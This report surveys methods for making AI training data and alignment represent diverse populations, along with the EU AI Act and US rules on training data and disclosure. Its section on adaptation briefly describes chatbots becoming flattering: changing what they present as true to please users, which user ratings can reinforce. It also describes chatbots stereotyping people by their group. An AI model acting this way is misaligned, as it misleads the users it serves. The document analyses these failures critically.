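Recruiting new annotators is expensive, so a developer may prefer to adjust the data it already has. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from opinion polling that works like importance weighting. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators.

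Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, but two-thirds of the annotators are type A. The weights are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. Only their ratio matters, so the developer can use each type A label once and each type B label twice.

The researchers tested this on 3,000 tweets that several people had labelled as offensive or not. They simulated two types of annotator, one more easily offended than the other, and trained a small language model on representative, skewed and corrected sets of labels. Skewed labels harmed the model's calibration, or how closely its predicted probabilities matched the share of people who found a tweet offensive. The harm grew as the two types differed more, and repeating the under-represented labels removed it. All the models were about equally accurate at classifying tweets as offensive or not.

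A single tweet shows why the two measures can differ. If 50% of type A and 90% of type B find it offensive, the true figure is 70%, but the skewed pool gives 63%. The majority verdict is "offensive" either way, so testing accuracy would not reveal the error.

The method did not help with hate speech on the full set of tweets, probably because annotators seldom applied that label, but it showed signs of helping on tweets that divided opinion. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles differences between real annotators, which may vary from tweet to tweet.

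Calibration probably matters even more for reward models, which Eckman and colleagues didn't test. If 60% of the population prefers the secular reply but 70% of a skewed pool does, the secular reply wins either way. At β = 5, though, the skew would reduce the share of religious replies from 12% to 1.4%.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied a related idea to chatbots. They used a lottery, like those that select citizens' assemblies, to pick 145 PRISM participants who matched American adults on seven characteristics. Each person counted equally, however many comparisons they had made. Models trained on the panel's comparisons followed a set of principles from the American public better than models trained on the full pool, despite having much less data. Training on everyone, weighted by their chance of selection, also helped,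 but less. The main experiments used a single panel, so the results may partly reflect chance, and some panel members lived outside the United States.

### Letting the public write the principles

Some developers replace part of the annotators' work with written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against a list of principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults what should be on the list. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

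The researchers didn't simply count the votes. They sorted participants into two groups with similar voting records and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

Suppose the groups make up 70% and 30% of participants. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 76% support overall. A second statement has 72% support in both groups. A simple vote would favour the first statement, but its consensus score is 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the second. The actual cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in both groups.

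The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ test than one trained on Anthropic's own list. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics. But the researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully the first model followed the public's principles.

Multiplying the rates gives a small group something like a veto, but the group still cannot get a principle adopted if the larger group dislikes it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that the process is still a kind of majority rule, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that it offers no formal guarantees. The organisers also had a lot of influence. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and they removed or merged so many statements that only 275 remained for the final selection.

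OpenAI has asked the public to check rules it had already written. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive requests. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or as impractical.

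The company later published the participants' reasons as well. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these reasons into two sets of criteria for judging replies. The full set keeps conflicting views, while the short one keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. The researchers acknowledge that the short set often reflects the dominant views in the group. Scores from either set matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time but predicted an individual's choice between two replies a little over 60% of the time, so a model that satisfies the group overall can still give many members replies they would not choose.

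### Three aims that people confuse

A developer who wants a model to respect different opinions could mean any of three things, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Each would lead to a different response if, for example, a user asked whether their town should ban cars from its centre and 70% of residents were in favour.

| Aim | What the model does | Designs that serve it |
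|---|---|---|
| Give the range of reasonable answers (Overton) | Presents the main views in one reply | Rewards for covering several views; a model that combines replies from others trained on particular communities |
| Adapt to the user (steerable) | Answers from the perspective the user wants | Separate rewards for individuals or groups |
| Match a population (distributional) | Supports the ban in 70% of its replies and opposes it in 30% | Training on the distribution of people's answers, weighted to match the population |

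*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to give several perspectives by itself. This suits a general assistant, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and too wide a range will make settled questions look open.

For the second, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) adds a hidden variable to the reward model to represent an annotator's tastes or circumstances. The same reply can then score highly for one person and poorly for another, so the two groups in the grief example would no longer have to share a score. Community Alignment is useful for this kind of training because it has many conversations per person.

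*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that base models, before post-training, already reflect the opinions in their data to some extent. Matching a population's opinions makes sense for a simulated opinion poll but much less sense for advice, because chance would determine whether a resident gets an argument for or against a proposed ban.

Adaptation becomes stereotyping when the model guesses a person's views from their group. A model has reason to include faith in a reply about grief if the user mentions praying every morning, but not if the user just has an Irish surname. Adaptation becomes flattery when it changes what the model presents as true. A chatbot can take a parent's worries about a vaccine seriously and choose examples that address them, but it should give everyone the same figures for side effects. Users' ratings won't reliably prevent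 flattery, since people may rate a reply highly because it agrees with them. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about participants who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful.

### Whether models reproduce the variety of people

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested how well models imitate the answers of particular groups. They used World Values Survey data from five countries on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. Respondents fell into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The researchers described a member of each group to a model, collected its answers and scored three things from 0 to 1:

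- *Accuracy* is how close the model's answers are to each group's real answers.
- *Adaptability* is whether the groups differ from one another as much as they do in the survey.
- *Structure* is whether the right groups differ. If retired and young people give very different answers in the survey, they should also do so in the model's version.

Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 but the median structure score was only 0.06. Giving every group the overall average answer was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 cases, so the accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Some of the survey's groups are probably small, so chance differences between them may lower the structure score, but they are unlikely to explain such a poor result.

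Most models understated the differences between groups. In nine cases, models without extra training exaggerated the differences instead, and only one of those cases showed even a slight resemblance to the real pattern. This is close to stereotyping, because the model responds strongly to a description of someone's age or education, but in the wrong way.

The researchers also fine-tuned six models on typical German or Mexican answers to other survey questions. When the models wrote out full answers, the Mexican version moved 0.037 closer to Mexico's average on the same scale, while its overall score for reproducing differences within the country hardly changed. The German version moved 0.087 further from Germany's average. In both countries, the models' answers for different groups became more alike, as expected, since the training data gave one typical answer for the whole country. A developer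 who checked only the Mexican average would have considered the training a success.

### Whether models reproduce the variety of their data

Models can also produce text that is less varied than their training data. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared reviews of 742 books on the website Goodreads with reviews that models wrote. Readers' average opinion of a book ranged from very negative to very positive, but the reviews by one chatbot, Llama 2, were positive for nearly all of the books. Changing the prompt or adding randomness didn't solve the problem. The results suggested that post-training largely caused it.

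Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested three families of models with public training data. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. Their score estimates the number of clearly different continuations, after allowing for differences between the openings.

The researchers tried three methods of decoding, or choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Nucleus sampling draws at random from only the most probable tokens, while ancestral sampling draws from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

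| | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Ancestral sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Nucleus sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Ancestral sampling would match the training data if a model's probabilities were exactly right, so the 8% to 12% loss in that row comes from the models themselves. For OLMo, the loss under greedy decoding is nearly three times as large. A developer can therefore recover much of the lost variety by changing the decoding method.

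The continuations were only two to four tokens long, too short to express an opinion, so the study provides little evidence about whether minority views survive. Wu and Farnia also propose generating several answers to each prompt and giving more weight to the unusual ones, but this can't recover a view that the model never produces.

### A theory of representative generation

*Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) examines whether a guarantee against this kind of narrowing is mathematically possible. In the paper's model, a program sees one example after another from an unknown collection, such as all pictures of animals. It must eventually produce only new examples from that collection. A program that produced only new pictures of cats would pass this test.

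The researchers therefore also require that, at every step, the program's chance of producing a member of a group be close to that group's share of the distinct examples so far. If a third of the pictures show cats, a third dogs and a third rabbits, the program must produce all three about equally often.

Some program can provably meet both conditions if the possible collections can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one, and there are finitely many groups that don't overlap. With infinitely many groups, it can be impossible. There is also a practical obstacle, because a program that can only make a limited number of checks at each step, such as whether a picture is in the collection, can't always succeed, though it could if the groups didn't matter.

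The theory doesn't provide a way to train a language model. It also takes the data's proportions as the standard. If 1% of the examples come from a group, about 1% of the output will reflect that group. The guarantee therefore prevents a model from producing a narrower range of output than its data contains, but it doesn't correct data that was skewed from the start.

### Should a model represent opinion at all?

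One objection is that a model should be accurate and principled, whatever people think. This is right for questions of fact, because a poll can't settle whether a conspiracy theory is true. Less variety in a model's output can even be an improvement. Wu and colleagues found that models used fewer methods than human programmers but more often wrote correct and efficient code.

Popular opinion can also be unjust. One request in the OpenAI study came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. One criterion for judging replies was that the model should help as long as its advice was legal. Raters opposed this criterion on average, but a developer shouldn't need their approval to refuse. Hitzig and colleagues themselves warn that a higher crowd score isn't always better, because the criteria can conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

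Accuracy doesn't determine whether a grieving person should get a religious or a secular reply. If a developer ignores opinion on such questions, the model still has a default, and the 21 models in Meta's survey all had nearly the same one. Someone also has to write the principles a model follows. Huang and colleagues argue, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that people may accept principles they disagree with if the process for choosing them was fair. A company's staff can write good principles, but they have no special authority to decide for everyone else.

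The case for representation is therefore stronger when it concerns who helps write the rules than when it means copying the average answer. Public input also requires more thought than a quick ranking allows. OpenAI's participants judged each case separately, so someone could ask for fewer limits on erotic content without considering how to protect children. A developer would learn more by showing people such conflicts and giving them time to discuss what they would give up. If questions remain contested, presenting the reasonable views or letting the user choose a perspective is usually better than training the model to side with the majority, unless government rules on neutrality limit that choice.

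## What laws and documentation require of training data

The European Union's AI Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" for sensitive uses such as hiring, while companies that build general-purpose models have other, much lighter duties.

### Article 10, phrase by phrase

Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include job-applicant screening programs and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires the data a developer uses for training, validation and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must meet all these standards "in view of the intended purpose".

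*Relevant* is the simplest requirement. A company that hires bus drivers should not train its screening program on the CVs of accountants.

The article doesn't give a number or formula for *sufficiently representative*. It also requires data to have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. This wording doesn't settle whether the data should be a miniature of the population or provide enough coverage of each group. Coverage seems closer to the article's aim, since a miniature may include too few wheelchair users to reveal a problem, but a regulator could accept either. A developer may also meet the standard by combining datasets, using one to fill gaps in another.

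The phrase "to the best extent possible" softens the requirement that data be error-free and complete. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that early drafts lacked it. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article also omits it, saying that datasets must be "representative, and free of errors". The summary has no legal force, so a company should work from the article itself.

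The phrase *in view of the intended purpose* determines what the other phrases require. Data must reflect the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A tool for hiring nurses in rural Portugal may need different data from one used in Lisbon.

The developer also has to write down its assumptions about what the data measures, for example that past managers' ratings reflect the quality of people's work. It must then look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take steps against them and identify gaps in the data. These duties require a careful process but do not require equal results under any of the fairness criteria.

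### Why "intended purpose" fits a general-purpose model badly

The Act measures representativeness against a specific use, but it defines general-purpose models as having no such use. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* quotes the Act's definition of an intended purpose, which includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider has stated. Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes a general-purpose model as able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

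Article 10 avoids the contradiction by applying to systems instead of models. Once a company turns a general-purpose model into a CV-ranking tool, the data can be judged against that purpose. But by then another company has already pretrained the model, and the tool's maker usually can't inspect or change the pretraining data. The article's wording leaves room for dispute over how far the tool's maker is responsible for that data. The maker can at least choose suitable data for any further training and for testing.

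### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Public summary of training data, for models released since 2 August 2025 | Already applies; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
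| Public summary, for older models | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 10, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A supplier could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption may not last long for tools built on general-purpose models, because suppliers often replace the underlying model, and a regulator could well treat that as a significant change.

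### What the providers of models owe

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models can be exempt from the duty to inform those companies, but not from the other two. None of these duties requires the training data to be representative.

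The summary follows a fixed form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training. A provider that omits the summary or fills it in incorrectly risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

One stated aim of the form is to help companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data, so that they can protect people against discrimination and respect cultural and linguistic diversity, but the form is poorly suited to this. The provider describes the languages in the data, with particular attention to the EU's official ones, but doesn't have to say how much text there is in each. It reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion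 (a ten-thousandfold range), or more than 10 trillion.

Two companies could each train a model on 12 trillion tokens, one with 100 million tokens of Maltese and the other with 10 billion. Both could tick the top box for dataset size and list Maltese, although a Maltese speaker would probably find the second model much better.

Information about people is even scarcer. A provider has to describe the regional or demographic makeup of its overall data only where that information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give. Few developers know the age, sex or race of the people who wrote the web pages they train on, so most can leave this out. The form has a space for data from human labellers and raters, but no question about who those people were.

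The form also requires little information about filtering. The provider describes its overall data as it stands after processing and explains how it removed illegal content, but it doesn't have to describe filters that select pages for quality. The summary would not show that a blocklist had removed most pages about lesbians unless the provider chose to mention it.

The list of websites may be more useful. A provider that collects its own web data must name the top 10% of the domains it used, by amount of content. An outsider could count how many are Portuguese or Polish. But small communities seldom run websites that large, so their absence from the list wouldn't show that they are missing from the training data.

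The Commission's form does not require the exact mix of sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. This is reasonable, since a good mix is expensive to find. But the mix determines how much a model trains on each language, so the form omits the figure that speakers of small languages need most.

### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Suppose an Irish supermarket chain rents a general-purpose model and builds a tool that ranks applicants for jobs in its shops. Raman and colleagues would call the model's owner the provider and the chain the deployer. Under EU law, the chain is also the provider of the ranking tool because it puts a high-risk system into service under its own name, so Article 10 will bind it.

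| | Company that supplies the model | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Publishes the training summary; explains the model's abilities and limits; agrees in writing what information and access it will give the chain | States the tool's purpose; uses suitable data for any training and testing; looks for bias and corrects it |
| Raman and colleagues' proposals | Discloses who uses the model and in which fields; funds research on how its choices affect later products | Discloses how it uses the model and whether it personalises results; collects group data safely; tests before and after launch |

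The chain could begin with 500 invented CVs, each submitted once under a typical Irish name and once under a typical Nigerian one. Suppose the tool shortlists 150 of the CVs with Irish names (30%) and 120 of those with Nigerian names (24%). The chain would then know that names affect the ranking, but not why. It could repeat the test with simpler instructions, and then with a different model. If the gap remains with the new instructions but disappears with the other model, the rented model is probably the cause.

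The chain can immediately hide the names or change models, but it can't fix the rented model's pretraining data, and the supplier may never hear of the problem. This is why Raman and colleagues want suppliers to disclose which businesses use their models. If forty employers rent the same model, an auditor who knows which employers they are can check whether they keep rejecting the same applicants. Otherwise, the supplier can blame the employer's instructions while the employer blames the model.

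Raman and colleagues also recommend using several kinds of test, because each misses something. Invented CVs can isolate the effect of a name but may not resemble real applications, while records of past applicants are more realistic. After launch, the chain can monitor results and take complaints, although rejected applicants rarely know how the tool treated anyone else. Outside auditors may notice problems that the chain has no incentive to find, but they usually have less access.

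The European Union's Omnibus slightly strengthens the chain's position by making suppliers liable to a fine if they fail to provide the required help, and suppliers of open-source general-purpose models aren't exempt. A gap remains if the chain instead uses a finished chatbot to rank CVs. The chatbot's maker would normally have to share documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, but it can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

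Raman and colleagues say the supplier should not yet have to disclose its pretraining data as well, partly because the information is often secret and partly because researchers don't know how to interpret it. They also doubt that anyone can completely remove bias from a general-purpose model. For example, a model that has lost the ability to produce racist language might be unable to find old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes.

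Their argument is strong for the supermarket, which would learn little about its CV tool from a list of web domains. It is weaker for language coverage, because someone choosing a model for Maltese speakers would benefit from knowing how much Maltese was in its training data. It is also weaker for some stereotypes, which followed the training data quite closely in the experiments with CLIP and LAION.

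### Using sensitive data to find bias

The invented CVs can't show whether the tool marks applicants down for something more common among real applicants from a minority, such as a particular address or a gap in employment. To find out, the chain has to know each applicant's group. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and political opinions. Age and sex are not on that list, so testing for bias by age or sex is legally much simpler.

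The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, extends it to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, including developers of general-purpose models. The exception already applies, so companies can test their systems before the high-risk duties begin.

The European Commission had proposed to allow such processing where it was "necessary", a looser test than before. The EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping "strictly necessary", as the National Law Review reported, and lawmakers did so, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A company must also meet these conditions:

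- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company keeps a record of it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the storage period, whichever comes first.
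- The company records why it needed the data.

These rules protect applicants but make testing harder. The chain may have to delete its records after correcting the tool, then collect new ones when the supplier updates the model. The ban on sharing could prevent an outside researcher from checking the chain's figures, and the chain can't simply send its data to the supplier so the tool can be repaired.

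The dilemma is worst for small groups. If 40 of the chain's 2,000 applicants are Irish Travellers, an ethnic minority, the tool might shortlist eight of them (20%) compared with 25% of everyone else. With so few Travellers, the margin of error on their rate is about 12 percentage points either way, so the gap may be due to chance. The chain would have collected everyone's ethnicity without getting a clear answer, and the 40 Travellers would be among the easiest people to identify if the data leaked.

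If organisations refuse to collect the data, a real gap of five points would go unnoticed. Guessing people's ethnicity from their names or writing avoids having to ask them, but it produces many errors for small groups and takes away people's choice. Raman and colleagues warn that recording or inferring identity can expose non-citizens and queer people, among others, to surveillance. They suggest that organisations collect as few characteristics as possible and keep collection, storage and analysis separate.

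The chain should therefore start with invented CVs, then ask applicants to volunteer the information through a separate form that recruiters can't see. Several years of applications would give a better estimate for Travellers, but the chain would need a strong justification for storing them that long. Outside high-risk systems, Article 4a permits such tests but does not require them.

### The American approach

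Federal policy in the United States has focused on what the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers, and its examples of distortion include image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

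Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 gave federal agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as model cards, which describe a model and its limits, and for a way to report answers that violate the guidance's principles. A company can largely comply by disclosing its system prompts, specifications and test results.

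The EU rule concerns whether the data suits the people on whom a company will use a system. The American order covers a model's answers and doesn't specify whose language or pictures the model should learn from, so a model could satisfy it and still work badly in Navajo. It is also unclear how the order applies to some fairness work. An official might regard a dataset with equal numbers of male and female engineers as a correction of skewed web data, or as an ideological judgement, so a developer who sells to the government would be wise to document its reasons for such choices. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to private customers.

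States and cities have gone further on discrimination. As first passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required developers to describe their training data and its possible biases to customers. Legislators then postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and kept debating its contents, so companies should check the current text. New York City has a law on automated hiring tools, but Raman and colleagues point out that it exempts systems with human oversight, even though such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

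### What documentation lets outsiders check

Researchers called for better records of training data long before laws required them. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a set of written answers about why and how its makers built it. If the data is a sample, the makers should say what it is a sample of, whether it is representative, and how they checked. They should also say whether the data identifies groups by age or sex, and how those groups are distributed.

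A provenance record is narrower than a datasheet. It lists where each part of a dataset came from, under what licence, and what the developer did to it. An outsider can use it to find the original source and look for missing groups. Outsiders mostly have to take a datasheet on trust if they can't access the data.

Compliance with the EU's summary rule began slowly. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only short descriptions that fell far below the required detail. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched again in January and found no summaries from those three companies, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. They did find four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored all five on up to 242 points:

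| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In response to the form's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information. Bielik's developers, by contrast, volunteered that their Polish model was trained on Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two small languages of Poland, information that speakers of those languages can use.

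The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how good its data is. Bria got a high score partly because it uses only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data. An outsider could read Bria's summary without learning who appears in the training data.

Larger companies started publishing around the time enforcement began. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* followed on 2 September. The second summary also covers later releases of the model, although the Commission's rules require an update if further training changes the content significantly. By early August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had assessed 39 summaries and found that none mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits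 over AI training (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, many vague or incomplete, and cites a report that EU officials are investigating compliance.

Developers' own descriptions are similarly broad. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic describing Claude 4's training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, material from other companies and paid contractors, conversations from consenting users, and data Anthropic generated itself. Users can learn from this list whether their chats might be included, but not whether the data contains much text in a particular language, such as Yoruba.

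Disclosure has changed some datasets, most clearly when outsiders could examine the data itself. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures, after researchers found slurs among its labels. LAION took its LAION-5B dataset offline in 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version the next year. Both changes removed harmful material but didn't add people who were missing from the data.

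Microsoft decided to collect more varied faces after *Gender Shades* publicly tested its product and reported error rates for each group. This is the stronger example of a step toward better coverage, but it followed a product test rather than a document about training data. The EU summaries have produced a smaller result so far. The Apertus team told Blankvoort and colleagues that it would use their criticisms to improve its next summary.

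The Commission could make the form far more useful by requiring developers to report the amount of text in each language, before and after filtering. Software already identifies most large languages, so developers could produce these figures without much work and flag those where the software is unreliable. Reporting in broad bands, such as 1 to 10 billion tokens, would protect most of the commercial secret and still let a Maltese speaker tell the two imaginary models apart.
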